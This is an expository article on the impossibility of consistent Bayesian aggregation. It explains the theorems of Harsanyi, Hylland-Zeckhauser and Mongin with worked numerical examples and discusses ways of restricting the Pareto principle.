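# The impossibility of consistent Bayesian aggregation: the theorems of Hylland and Zeckhauser and of Mongin

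## Harsanyi's theorem and what goes wrong when beliefs differ

Bayesian aggregation is the problem of merging several people's beliefs and values into one set of probabilities and one set of utilities, so that the group can decide as a single rational agent would. The problem matters to economists because, as Dietrich points out in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021), they routinely treat households, firms and governments as if each were one rational person. A natural condition on the merger is that the group should never overrule its members when they all agree. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in 1995, proved that this condition is hard to meet. Outside special cases, a group whose members differ in both beliefs and values can meet it only by adopting one member's beliefs, values or both. Under a somewhat stronger version of the condition, the group cannot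 be a rational agent at all.

In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin describes an insurer who is thinking of selling a new kind of policy and consults a panel of experts about which version to market. He does not know how to get probabilities from them, so he asks each expert to rank the versions and tries to build his own ranking from theirs. He wants his ranking to be coherent by the same standard of rational choice that the experts follow, and to put one version above another whenever every expert does.

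### States, acts and the Pareto principle

A state is a way the world might be, an outcome is what people end up with, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. Betting on a horse is an act whose outcome is a payout if the horse wins and a lost stake if it loses. An act may also assign to a state a lottery over outcomes, which is a gamble whose chances everybody knows, such as a coin toss. Known and unknown chances need separate treatment. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with roulette, where the probabilities are given, and horse racing, where each bettor has to judge them.

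Here, a person is Bayesian if they rank acts by expected utility. They assign a probability to each state and a utility to each outcome, and an outcome has the same utility in every state. To value an act, they multiply the utility of its outcome in each state by that state's probability and add up the results. They value a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their chances. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so doubling all of someone's utilities or adding 5 to each doesn't change their ranking. But Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy his seven axioms, exactly one probability distribution fits them. A Bayesian's choices therefore reveal the exact probability they assign to each event.

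The planner is whoever or whatever ranks acts on the group's behalf, and the planner's ranking is the group's ranking. The planner too has to be Bayesian, with probabilities and utilities of its own. Under the ex ante Pareto principle, the planner must also follow unanimous preferences between acts, where each person judges by their own beliefs and utilities. "Ex ante" means that people form these preferences before they know the state. The principle comes in three strengths:

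- *Pareto indifference*: if everyone is indifferent between two acts, so is the planner.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers one act to another, so does the planner.
- *Strong Pareto*: Pareto indifference holds, and in addition, if someone strictly prefers one act to another and nobody has the opposite preference, the planner sides with that person.

The ex post Pareto principle is much less demanding. It constrains the planner only when people agree about outcomes, not when they agree about acts whose outcomes are uncertain.

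### When everyone shares the same probabilities

The earliest result about planners of this kind, in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), was encouraging. It covers only lotteries, where the probabilities are given as part of each option. If every person and the planner rank lotteries by expected utility, and Pareto indifference holds, then the planner's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual utility functions, plus a constant.

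The proof has a reputation for being opaque, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an argument for two people that uses hardly any mathematics. The following is a variant of it. Suppose outcome A is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, B is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Bob, and N (for "nothing") is worth 0 to both. Set the planner's utility for N at zero, and write *a* for its utility for A and *b* for its utility for B. Let C be another outcome, worth 0.6 to Ann and 0.7 to Bob. A coin toss between C and N is then worth 0.3 to Ann and 0.35 to Bob. In a second gamble, heads gives A with probability 0.6 and otherwise N, and tails gives B with probability 0.7 and otherwise N. This is also worth 0.3 to Ann and 0.35 to Bob. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the two gambles, so the planner must be too. The planner values the first gamble at half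 its utility for C, and the second at half of 0.6*a* + 0.7*b*. Its utility for C is therefore 0.6*a* + 0.7*b*, which is Ann's utility times one weight plus Bob's utility times another. The argument does not depend on the particular numbers 0.6 and 0.7.

Pareto indifference alone does not determine the signs of the weights. Harsanyi's 1955 proof used only this condition, though he suggested a stronger one in a footnote. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, explains what stronger conditions add. If the planner must rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does, no weight can be negative. Under strong Pareto, all the weights are positive. In the example, Ann prefers A to N and Bob is indifferent, so strong Pareto requires the planner to prefer A to N, which means *a* is above zero.

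The theorem drew attention mainly as an argument for utilitarianism. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill had held that the good of a society is the sum of the good of its members, but as Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, they offered almost no defence of summing rather than, say, giving extra weight to people who are badly off. Harsanyi derived the sum from a standard theory of rational choice and respect for unanimity. The economist Paul Samuelson called the results "the resurrection for ethics of additive hedonism". Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utilities in the theorem represent a person's choices among gambles and need not measure how well off the person is. If utility were the square root of well-being, adding up utilities would favour equal distributions of well-being over unequal ones with the same total, which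 utilitarianism does not. Greaves replies on Harsanyi's behalf that before decision theory the word "well-being" had no precise quantity attached to it, so there was no independent measure that his utilities had to match. The theorem also leaves open how much weight each person gets, and making the weights equal requires an added premise of impartiality.

The dispute over what the sum means matters less here than an easily overlooked premise of the lottery setting, which is that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Ann, Bob and the planner all used one half when they valued the coin toss. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that people who face the same lotteries can therefore differ only in what they want. They find this restrictive, because much political disagreement is between people who all want peace and prosperity but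 have different ideas about how to get there. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) stresses that in Savage's theory different rational agents may reasonably hold different beliefs, so we cannot dismiss such differences as somebody's mistake.

### Ann and Bob disagree about an event

The outcomes are still A, B and N. Let E be the event that it rains on Saturday, to which Ann gives probability 0.8 and Bob gives 0.2. They still agree on the probabilities for coin tosses and other lotteries.

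Under the act "A if E, B if not", Ann gets her preferred outcome, A, if E occurs, and Bob gets his, B, if it doesn't. Ann thinks E has an 80% chance of occurring, while Bob thinks it has only a 20% chance, so the act is worth 0.8 to each of them. A fair lottery between A and B is worth only 0.5 to each, so both prefer the act.

Suppose a planner gives Ann and Bob equal weights of one half. It values A and B at 0.5 each, so it values the act, which always leads to one or the other, at 0.5 whatever probability it gives to E. The lottery is also worth 0.5 to it, so the planner is indifferent although Ann and Bob both strictly prefer the act. This already violates weak Pareto. If a random device now replaces the act by N one time in ten, Ann and Bob still prefer the modified act to the lottery by a wide margin, but the planner prefers the lottery.

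| Option | Worth to Ann | Worth to Bob | Worth to a planner with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A if E, B if not | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Fair lottery between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A if E, B if not, but N one time in ten | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The act is in effect a bet for a prize that exactly one of them will win. Their utilities add up to 1 in every state, but their expected utilities add up to 1.6. The planner can tell that this total is 0.6 too high without having an opinion about the weather. Gilboa and colleagues report that the decision analyst Howard Raiffa noticed the same pattern in 1968. He observed that a panel of experts may all prefer one option to another even though the other has the higher expected utility when calculated from their average utilities and average probabilities, and he thought that in such a case the averages gave the right answer.

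Ann and Bob agree on the act for opposite reasons, and in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) therefore doubts that such agreement should bind anyone. He also shows that it is common. If two people have different probabilities and rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, then under Savage's axioms there are infinitely many pairs of acts on which they agree for conflicting reasons. Market trades rest largely on this kind of agreement, and Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, write that Mongin's theorem calls into question the usual practice of judging financial markets by the ex ante Pareto principle.

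### Why no other compromise works

The trouble may lie with equal weights, because a planner can pass the test above by favouring the same person in both utilities and beliefs. Suppose the planner gives Ann a weight of 0.7 and Bob 0.3, and assigns E a probability of 0.7. The act "A if E, B if not" is then worth 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 to the planner, and 0.522 after the one-in-ten replacement by N. Both exceed the lottery's 0.5, so the planner agrees with Ann and Bob.

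This planner violates Pareto indifference on other acts. Ann is indifferent between the act "A if E, otherwise N" and the lottery "A with chance 0.8, otherwise N", because 0.8 is her probability for E. Bob is also indifferent, because he gets nothing he values either way. Pareto indifference therefore requires the planner to be indifferent too. Let *p* be the planner's probability for E and *a*, as before, its utility for A, which is also Ann's weight. The planner values the act at *p* × *a* and the lottery at 0.8 × *a*. These are equal only if *p* = 0.8 or *a* = 0, so a planner who gives Ann any weight must share her probability for E.

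The same reasoning applies to Bob. He is indifferent between "B if E, otherwise N" and "B with chance 0.2, otherwise N", and Ann is indifferent between them too. The planner must therefore also be indifferent, which requires *p* × *b* = 0.2 × *b*, so a planner who gives Bob any weight must put the probability of E at 0.2. No planner can assign E both probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, so either Ann or Bob gets no weight.

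This argument does not rely on Harsanyi's theorem. With only A, B and N, any utility function for the planner is trivially a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's, so the argument covers every choice of utilities. It also works however small the disagreement is. If Ann had said 0.51 and Bob 0.50, the two comparisons would have required the planner to hold both probabilities at once. A planner who settled on 0.505 would still depart from their unanimous judgements, though only by small amounts of utility.

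The result does not depend on exact indifference, because a small change to the options turns Ann and Bob's indifference into a strict preference. The planner who gives Ann a weight of 0.7 and E a probability of 0.7 values "A if E, otherwise N" at 0.49 and "A with chance 0.8, otherwise N" at 0.56. Suppose that, one time in twenty, the act is replaced by a fair lottery between A and B, and the 0.8 lottery is replaced by N. Ann values the modified act at 0.785 and the modified lottery at 0.76, while Bob values them at 0.025 and 0, so both strictly prefer the modified act. The planner values the modified act at 0.4905 and the modified lottery at 0.532, and so violates weak Pareto. The same method works for every planner who violates Pareto indifference here, provided the chance of replacement is small enough, because Ann and Bob both prefer the fair lottery to N.

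The planner must therefore ignore either Ann or Bob. If it ignores Bob, it gives E probability 0.8, values A above N, and is indifferent between B and N, so it ranks acts exactly as Ann does. This ranking satisfies weak Pareto, because Ann strictly prefers whatever both people strictly prefer. Pareto indifference alone would also permit a negative weight, which would reverse Ann's whole ranking, but weak Pareto rules that out, again because both people prefer the fair lottery to N.

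It does not satisfy strong Pareto. Bob prefers B to N and Ann is indifferent, so strong Pareto requires the planner to prefer B to N, but a planner who copies Ann is indifferent. A planner who copies Bob fails in the same way over A and N. So no Bayesian planner for Ann and Bob satisfies strong Pareto. Mongin proves in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that the same holds for any two people whose probabilities differ and whose utility functions are not rescaled or reversed copies of each other. In larger groups, such a planner is possible in slightly more cases.

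## The theorems, their proof and their exceptions

The example of Ann and Bob involves two people with simple beliefs and tastes. Two general theorems, which start from different assumptions, cover groups of any size.

### Procedures and single groups

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, study procedures for merging opinions. A procedure takes in a profile, which is a list of everyone's probabilities and utilities, and returns one set of each for the group. The group then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. They impose four conditions:

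- The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities.
- The group's utilities depend only on the members' utilities.
- If all members have the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
- For every profile, the group's choice is Pareto optimal, so there is never another available act that the members would unanimously prefer.

They prove that the rule for beliefs must then be dictatorial. The group takes over one particular member's probabilities, whatever the others believe.

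The first two conditions, together called separate aggregation, are appealing. A government, for example, might want to get its probabilities from scientists and its utilities from voters, without letting either affect the other. But a procedure might avoid the impossibility by letting the influence of Ann's beliefs depend on what she wants. Or the impossibility might come from requiring one procedure to handle every possible profile, when a real group has only one.

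Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, takes one fixed profile and asks whether any Bayesian planner satisfies the Pareto principle for it, without assuming separate aggregation. If the members are diverse enough, in a sense defined below, only dictatorial planners satisfy the weaker Pareto conditions, and no planner satisfies strong Pareto. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish had already proved a two-person version in 1989.

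Mongin's 1995 paper uses Savage's framework, which has no lotteries. But Savage's axioms imply that events can be divided into pieces as improbable as one likes, and Mongin uses these pieces in place of the coin tosses in Harsanyi's theorem. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* he proves the same results more simply, with a finite number of states and lotteries among the outcomes. The rest of this section uses that version.

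### Which diversity produces which dictator

A probability dictator is a member whose probabilities are the same as the planner's, and a utility dictator is a member whose utilities are the same as the planner's up to scale. Which kind of dictator appears depends on how the members differ.

Utility functions are affinely independent if nobody's can be written as a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant, where weights may be negative. Mongin notes that when the outcomes include lotteries, this is equivalent to each person having a pair of outcomes where they prefer one to the other and everyone else is indifferent. Probabilities are linearly independent if nobody's are a weighted sum of the others'. These conditions are mild for two people. Their utility functions are affinely independent unless they are rescaled or reversed copies of each other, and their probabilities are linearly independent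 whenever they differ at all.

| How the group differs | Pareto indifference | Weak Pareto | Strong Pareto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affinely independent utilities | Probability dictator | Probability dictator | No planner unless everyone has the same probabilities |
| Linearly independent probabilities | Utility dictator, possibly reversed | Utility dictator | No planner unless all utility functions are rescaled or reversed copies of one another |
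| Both | One person is both, possibly with utilities reversed | One person is both | No planner |

A "reversed" dictator is someone whose utility function the planner adopts with its sign flipped. Weak Pareto can rule this out only if all members share some strict preference, which they always do when their utilities are affinely independent. Each person then has a private pair of options between which only they have a preference. Everyone prefers a lottery with equal chances of each person's better option to the same lottery over the worse options. Mongin calls this shared preference a "rather curious consequence" of using independence to express diversity.

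### Proof for independent utilities

We number the people 1 to *n* and call the planner 0. Person *i* assigns probability *p*ᵢ(*s*) to state *s*, utility *u*ᵢ(*x*) to outcome *x*, and expected utility *U*ᵢ(*f*) to act *f*. The outcome *x* may be a lottery. We pick any outcome N and set its utility to zero for everyone, including the planner.

**Step 1.** By Pareto indifference, the planner's value for an act depends only on the *n* numbers *U*₁(*f*), ..., *U*ₙ(*f*). A coin toss can decide between two acts just as it can between two outcomes, so Harsanyi's theorem carries over to acts whose probabilities people may dispute, and the planner's value is a weighted sum of the *n* numbers plus a constant. Getting N in every state is worth zero to everyone, so the constant is zero:

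*U*₀(*f*) = Σ *a*ᵢ *U*ᵢ(*f*)

**Step 2.** Take an act that yields *x* in state *s* and N in every other state. Person *i* values it at *p*ᵢ(*s*) *u*ᵢ(*x*), so step 1 gives

*p*₀(*s*) *u*₀(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(*s*) *u*ᵢ(*x*)

**Step 3.** Take an act that yields *x* in every state. Probabilities drop out, and

*u*₀(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ *u*ᵢ(*x*)

**Step 4.** Multiply the equation in step 3 by *p*₀(*s*) and subtract the equation in step 2:

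Σ *a*ᵢ [*p*₀(*s*) − *p*ᵢ(*s*)] *u*ᵢ(*x*) = 0

**Step 5.** For a given state *s*, each *a*ᵢ [*p*₀(*s*) − *p*ᵢ(*s*)] is just a number, and the equation holds for every outcome *x*. If one of these numbers were not zero, we could solve for that person's utility function and express it as a weighted sum of the others'. Affine independence rules this out, so for every person and every state

*a*ᵢ [*p*₀(*s*) − *p*ᵢ(*s*)] = 0

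Each person therefore either has zero weight or shares the planner's probabilities for all states. The planner cares about something, so at least one person has a non-zero weight, and that person is a probability dictator.

Several people can have weight if their beliefs are identical. For example, a planner could add up the utilities of a group of people who share the same beliefs and ignore everyone else. If no two people have the same beliefs, only one person has any weight, and by step 3 the planner's utilities are also a copy of that person's, at least up to sign.

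Strong Pareto rules out zero weights. For each person, there is a pair of outcomes between which only that person has a preference. Strong Pareto requires the planner to share that preference, so the person's weight must be positive. With all weights positive, everyone's probabilities equal the planner's, by step 5. If the members' probabilities differ, no such planner exists.

Steps 2 and 3 use the same utility function *u*ᵢ in every state. Savage's axioms P3 and P4 ensure this, but Chambers and Hayashi (2006), in *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, argue that each axiom alone is incompatible with strong Pareto.

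The proof for linearly independent probabilities is a mirror image. Choose an outcome whose utility for the planner isn't zero, and divide the equation in step 2 by that utility. The planner's probabilities are then a weighted sum of individual probabilities, *p*₀ = Σ *c*ᵢ *p*ᵢ. Substituting this back into step 2 gives

Σ [*c*ᵢ *u*₀(*x*) − *a*ᵢ *u*ᵢ(*x*)] *p*ᵢ(*s*) = 0

Because the probabilities are linearly independent, every bracket is zero. So anyone with a non-zero weight has the planner's utility function, up to scale and possibly sign.

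Consistent aggregation is possible when people disagree only about probabilities or only about utilities. If everyone has the same utility function, as Mongin and Pivato point out, the planner's probabilities are a weighted average of the individual ones, a method known as linear pooling. If everyone has the same probabilities, the planner's utility function is Harsanyi's weighted sum of individual utilities.

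The proof also shows what separate aggregation adds. If utilities are independent and no two people share the same beliefs, then under weak Pareto the planner must adopt both the beliefs and the utilities of one person, say Carol. If people's beliefs then change in any way but their utilities don't, separate aggregation ensures that the group's utilities remain Carol's. Everybody else still has zero weight, so the group's probabilities must still be Carol's. She also still determines the group's beliefs if utilities change, because the rule for beliefs doesn't depend on utilities. Without separate aggregation, the dictator could be Carol for one profile and somebody else for another.

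This shortcut relies on lotteries. According to Mongin and Pivato, Hylland and Zeckhauser worked instead with axioms from social choice theory, including a version of Kenneth Arrow's "independence of irrelevant alternatives", and did not use Harsanyi's theorem. In Arrow's original form, this condition requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how the members rank those two.

### Planners who copy nobody

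Mongin concedes that with three or more people, the independence conditions become "more technical, less interpretable". But they can't simply be dropped, because without them there can be planners who copy nobody.

Suppose three people give event E probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The first has utility function *v*, the second has *w*, and the third has *v* + *w*. If *v* measures how well a policy does for jobs and *w* how well it does for the environment, the third person cares about both. The planner gives them weights of 1, 2 and 2. The table shows what each person contributes to the planner's valuation of an outcome if E occurs and if it doesn't.

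| Person | Weight | Probability of E | Utility | Contribution if E | Contribution if not E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 0.2 | *v* | 0.2*v* | 0.8*v* |
| Second | 2 | 0.4 | *w* | 0.8*w* | 1.2*w* |
| Third | 2 | 0.8 | *v* + *w* | 1.6*v* + 1.6*w* | 0.4*v* + 0.4*w* |
| Sum | | | | 1.8*v* + 2.4*w* | 1.2*v* + 1.6*w* |

The sums, 0.6 × (3*v* + 4*w*) and 0.4 × (3*v* + 4*w*), are the valuations of a Bayesian planner who gives E a probability of 0.6 and has the utility function 3*v* + 4*w*. Nobody in the group has that probability or that utility function. All three weights are positive, so the planner even satisfies strong Pareto.

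This works because the terms in step 4 can cancel. The third person's utility function contains both *v* and *w*, so their disagreement with the planner about E can offset the other two disagreements. This requires the third person's probability to be on one side of the planner's and the other two people's to be on the other, so the third person's must be the highest or lowest of the three. Here the planner can use any probability between 0.4 and 0.8, each with its own set of weights. If the third person had given E a probability of 0.3, between the other two, no planner would satisfy strong Pareto.

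The other exception needs only two people, but their interests must be exactly opposed. The first has utility function *u* and gives E a probability of 0.6, while the second has −*u* and gives it 0.4. With weights of 2 and 1, the planner's utility function is 2*u* − *u* = *u*. Its valuation of an outcome if E occurs is 2 × 0.6*u* − 0.4*u* = 0.8*u*, and if E doesn't occur it is 2 × 0.4*u* − 0.6*u* = 0.2*u*. So the planner has the first person's utilities but gives E a probability of 0.8, higher than either person's.

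Strong Pareto allows a planner to be more confident of E than anyone it represents. Two people with opposite interests can agree only on bets, and here they agree only on those that the first person wins if E occurs. For example, each expects to gain 0.2 from a bet that yields *u* = 1 if E occurs and *u* = −1 if not. A planner with the first person's utilities likes such bets more the higher its probability of E, so no unanimous preference counts against its overconfidence. Although the Pareto principle does not exclude this, there is little reason for a group to form its beliefs this way.

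### How special the exceptions are

The second exception requires the two people's utilities to be exactly opposed, so it fails if they rank even one pair of outcomes the same way. Then, unless their utilities are identical up to scale, the two-person theorem applies and the planner has to copy one of them.

The first exception is more robust, but only if E is the only thing the three people disagree about. Their probabilities for E are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, so the gap between the first person and the third is three times the gap between the first and the second. For a planner with three positive weights to exist, the first gap must also be three times the second for every other event. If they gave some event F probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, such a planner could exist and give F a probability of 0.3. If they instead gave F probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, their probabilities would be linearly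 independent and dictatorship would be the only possibility, even under weak Pareto.

With *k* states, at most *k* people can have linearly independent probabilities, and with *m* outcomes, at most *m* − 1 people can have affinely independent utilities. Five committee members who face one yes-or-no question and three possible outcomes therefore fail both independence conditions, however much their beliefs and preferences differ.

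When the conditions fail, a good planner often exists, though not always. Add two people to Ann and Bob: one who wants A, as Ann does, but shares Bob's probability of 0.2 for E, and one who wants B but shares Ann's 0.8. The act "A if E, B if not" no longer has unanimous support, because both newcomers value it at only 0.2. A planner who weights all four equally gives E a probability of one half, values A and B equally, and satisfies strong Pareto. Any other Bayesian planner also satisfies strong Pareto if their probability for E lies strictly between 0.2 and 0.8 and their utility function is a sum of the two tastes with positive weights. Such a planner would still exist if the four people's beliefs or tastes changed slightly.

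The newcomers break the link between what people believe and what they want. To make this precise, suppose everyone prefers some outcome G to N. We can then scale each person's utilities so that N is worth 0 and G is worth 1, and scale the weights so that they add up to 1. Step 2, applied to G, makes the planner's probabilities the weighted average of the individual probabilities, and step 3 does the same for utilities. For any other outcome, step 2 implies that the weighted average of probability times utility equals the product of the two weighted averages. So, under these weights, people's probabilities for each state must be uncorrelated with their utilities for each outcome. Conversely, any positive weights that make them uncorrelated yield a planner who satisfies strong Pareto.

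If two people differ in both belief and taste, their beliefs and tastes are always correlated, because any difference in belief comes with a difference in taste. A large population contains many combinations of belief and taste, so suitable weights are easier to find, but the same weights have to remove every correlation at once. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 states, and with ten outcomes there are 1,023 × 8 = 8,184 separate correlations to remove. A committee of a few dozen could do that only by coincidence. A country of millions might do it in a model of this size, but not necessarily in a more detailed one. In Savage's framework there are infinitely many states, so they outnumber the members of any group.

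Whether exceptions arise also depends on the kind of outcome. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, assumes independent utilities by giving each person a private pair of outcomes, which differ in utility only for that person. Such pairs are easy to find if outcomes specify who gets what and people care only about their own share, since one person can get slightly more while everyone else's share stays the same. The utilities of such people are affinely independent however many of them there are, so adding more never produces an exception. Exceptions are more likely when a large public chooses among a few outcomes that affect everyone, such as war and peace.

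Even where suitable weights exist, a planner seems to have little reason to use them. They count some people's interests more than others' only because doing so cancels a correlation between beliefs and values. In the three-person case, the weights can stop working if the third person changes their mind about E. A planner who weighted people equally for fairness would satisfy the Pareto principle only if beliefs and values happened to be uncorrelated.

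## Restricting the Pareto principle

According to Mongin, most writers would rather respond to the impossibility by giving up the ex ante Pareto principle than by giving up the assumption that the planner is Bayesian. His own argument against the principle, which circulated from 1997 and was published in a journal almost twenty years later, requires neither the theorem nor that assumption.

### Whether unanimity gives a planner a reason

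The argument has three premises. First, a planner who ranks one act above another should have reasons for doing so. Second, people's bare preferences are not such reasons, because a preference may express a mere taste or overlook something important, such as what a new motorway will do to the countryside. Third, the planner may not invent reasons, so it has to find them among people's reasons for their preferences. Ann and Bob each like their bet on the weather because they expect to win it. The planner cannot accept both reasons, and the premises give no way to choose between them. Ann and Bob's agreement therefore does not commit the planner to either accepting or rejecting the bet.

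Mongin's main illustration is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and ideas, which they hope will end a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to change little beyond adding some convenience, because they think their country is too small to interest foreign businesses. Everybody wants the bridge, and an international organisation is ready to pay for it. Mongin thinks the organisation should give this unanimity no weight.

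A defender of the Pareto principle should dispute the second premise. If people are entitled to run their own lives, the fact that they all want something is a reason to let them have it, whatever their reasons for wanting it. Few referendums would have much authority if the winning voters had to agree on their reasons. Mongin replies that deciding is different from preferring. A unanimous vote can make a decision legitimate even if some voters secretly preferred another option, so the organisation might owe the country its bridge without judging the bridge to be an improvement. Gilboa and colleagues make a similar point about two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning. They argue only that society cannot justify the duel by pointing to the agreement, not that anyone should stop it.

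This reply works better for a government that can stand aside than for a planner who has to choose. It also doesn't account for cases in which a person's authority over their own life seems to include their beliefs. If someone is deciding whether to have an operation that affects nobody else, we usually defer to their view of the odds. The case for the principle is strongest for choices like this and weakest for Ann and Bob's bet, where one person's win is the other's loss.

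### Agreement about outcomes

The economist Peter Hammond and others keep only the ex post Pareto principle, which they also apply to lotteries whose probabilities everyone knows. By Harsanyi's theorem, the planner's utilities are then still a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. On this view, people are the authorities on what they want, but not on factual questions such as whether it will rain, and a planner can check their opinions on those questions against the evidence.

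This approach doesn't determine the planner's probabilities. Mongin complains that its supporters offer at best the vague advice to use all relevant information. A planner with equal weights is still indifferent between the fair lottery and Ann and Bob's bet, but one that gives Ann more weight prefers the bet if it thinks rain more likely than not. The planner could even put the probability of rain at 0.95, although neither Ann nor Bob puts it above 0.8.

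John Broome, and later Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse, objected that outcomes are themselves uncertain prospects. Winning a house is an outcome in a simple model, but its value depends on whether the roof will last. Suppose a simple model lists the bet that pays N one time in ten as a single outcome, "holding the ticket". Ann and Bob each value the ticket at 0.72 and the fair lottery at 0.5, so the ex post principle requires the planner to prefer the ticket. If a more detailed model lists what the ticket pays in each state, a planner with equal weights values it at 0.45 and prefers the lottery, even though Ann and Bob have not changed their minds and nobody has new information about the weather.

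Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, show that the group's preference may keep reversing in this way as the model becomes more detailed. A ticket is so plainly a bet that a supporter of the ex post principle can refuse to call it an outcome. But it is hard to say where such refusals should stop, since A and B also contain uncertainties if we look closely enough. A sensible planner would stop at a level of detail below which people's beliefs no longer differ much. The proposals below need a similar stopping point, because they too treat some things as outcomes and ignore any uncertainty within them.

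### Agreement about probabilities

Gilboa and colleagues restrict the principle less severely. Their planner must respect unanimous indifference between two acts if everyone assigns each act the same probability of producing each outcome. Ann and Bob disagree about rain, so the condition doesn't cover their bet. In Savage's framework, a Bayesian planner satisfies the condition exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities come from linear pooling.

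The part about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again, because acts with agreed chances work like lotteries. The part about beliefs is less obvious. If Ann and Bob both give an event probability one half, each is indifferent between getting A if it occurs and N otherwise, and getting N if it occurs and A otherwise. The planner must be indifferent too, so if it values A above N, it also gives the event probability one half.

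Suppose there are two events to which Ann gives 0.8 and Bob 0.2, but the planner gives 0.6 to the first and 0.5 to the second. Savage's events are so finely divisible that we can construct a third event whose probability, for each of Ann, Bob and the planner, is halfway between that of the first event and that of the second event's complement. Ann and Bob both give this third event 0.5, but the planner gives it 0.55, which we have just ruled out. The planner's probability for an event can therefore depend only on Ann's and Bob's probabilities for it, and a similar construction shows that it depends on them linearly.

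The theorem does not fix the weights, which can differ between beliefs and utilities. A planner could rely mostly on Ann for facts and on Bob for values. Whether the planner likes the bet depends on the weights. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) adds conditions on how the planner's ranking responds when people's preferences change, and requires the ranking to treat everyone alike. Under the only rule that remains, the planner averages people's beliefs with equal weights, rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and adds up the rescaled utilities. If only Ann and Bob care about the outcome, this rule makes the planner indifferent between the bet and the lottery.

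Agreement about probabilities can be misleading too. Mongin imagines an urn with a few white balls, say 10%, and the rest black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. A planner who has seen neither ball asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who has drawn black answers 0.9, because the other ball is probably black. Someone who has drawn white answers 0.1. If both answer 0.1, both have drawn white, so the number is certainly even.

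Linear pooling gives 0.1. Suppose the two people will share a prize if the planner bets correctly on "even" or "odd". They agree on the probabilities and both want the prize, so the restricted principle, applied to strict preferences, requires the planner to bet on "odd" and lose. Mongin and Pivato make a similar objection with three states. The problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers, since each can then work out what the other saw. Mongin conjectures that in more complicated cases no fixed number of exchanges is always enough. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start with the same probabilities must still agree if their current probabilities are common knowledge. For such people, complete communication would remove the disagreement that caused the impossibility.

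### Pooling and learning

Linear pooling also fits badly with Bayesian learning, even when everybody receives the same evidence. Suppose Ann and Bob hear a rain forecast that is four times as likely to be issued if it is going to rain as if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds on rain by four, so Ann's odds go from 4:1 to 16:1 and Bob's go from 1:4 to 1:1.

| | Ann | Bob | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
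| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the forecast | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the forecast | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

A planner who pools the individuals' original beliefs linearly gives rain a probability of 0.50, then updates it to 0.80 by Bayes's rule when the forecast is for rain. A planner who pools their updated beliefs instead arrives at about 0.72. The difference can cost the planner money. Before the forecast, the planner would agree to pay 0.78 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, on condition that the forecast is for rain. If the planner pools again after hearing that forecast, the planner would sell the ticket for 0.74, losing 0.04 whether or not it rains.

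Geometric pooling avoids this. With equal weights, the planner multiplies the two probabilities for each state, takes the square root, and rescales the results to sum to one. For two states, this gives the geometric mean of Ann's and Bob's odds. If everyone's odds go up fourfold, so does the mean, and the planner reaches 0.80 whether the pooling comes before or after the updating.

Dietrich bases a theorem on this property. When everybody learns that an event has occurred, the planner's new preferences must be its old ones updated on that event. The planner's preferences must also change continuously with those of the individuals, and they must satisfy Pareto indifference when everybody has the same probabilities for every event. With three or more states, and tastes held fixed, the only planners that meet these conditions add utilities with fixed weights and pool beliefs geometrically.

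Dietrich restricts the Pareto condition so much because people can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. Everyone might believe that Brexit harms the British economy, some because they think government advisers said so and were right, others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. He conjectures that a planner who met both his conditions and those of Gilboa and colleagues would have to take all beliefs from one person, which would again be a kind of dictatorship.

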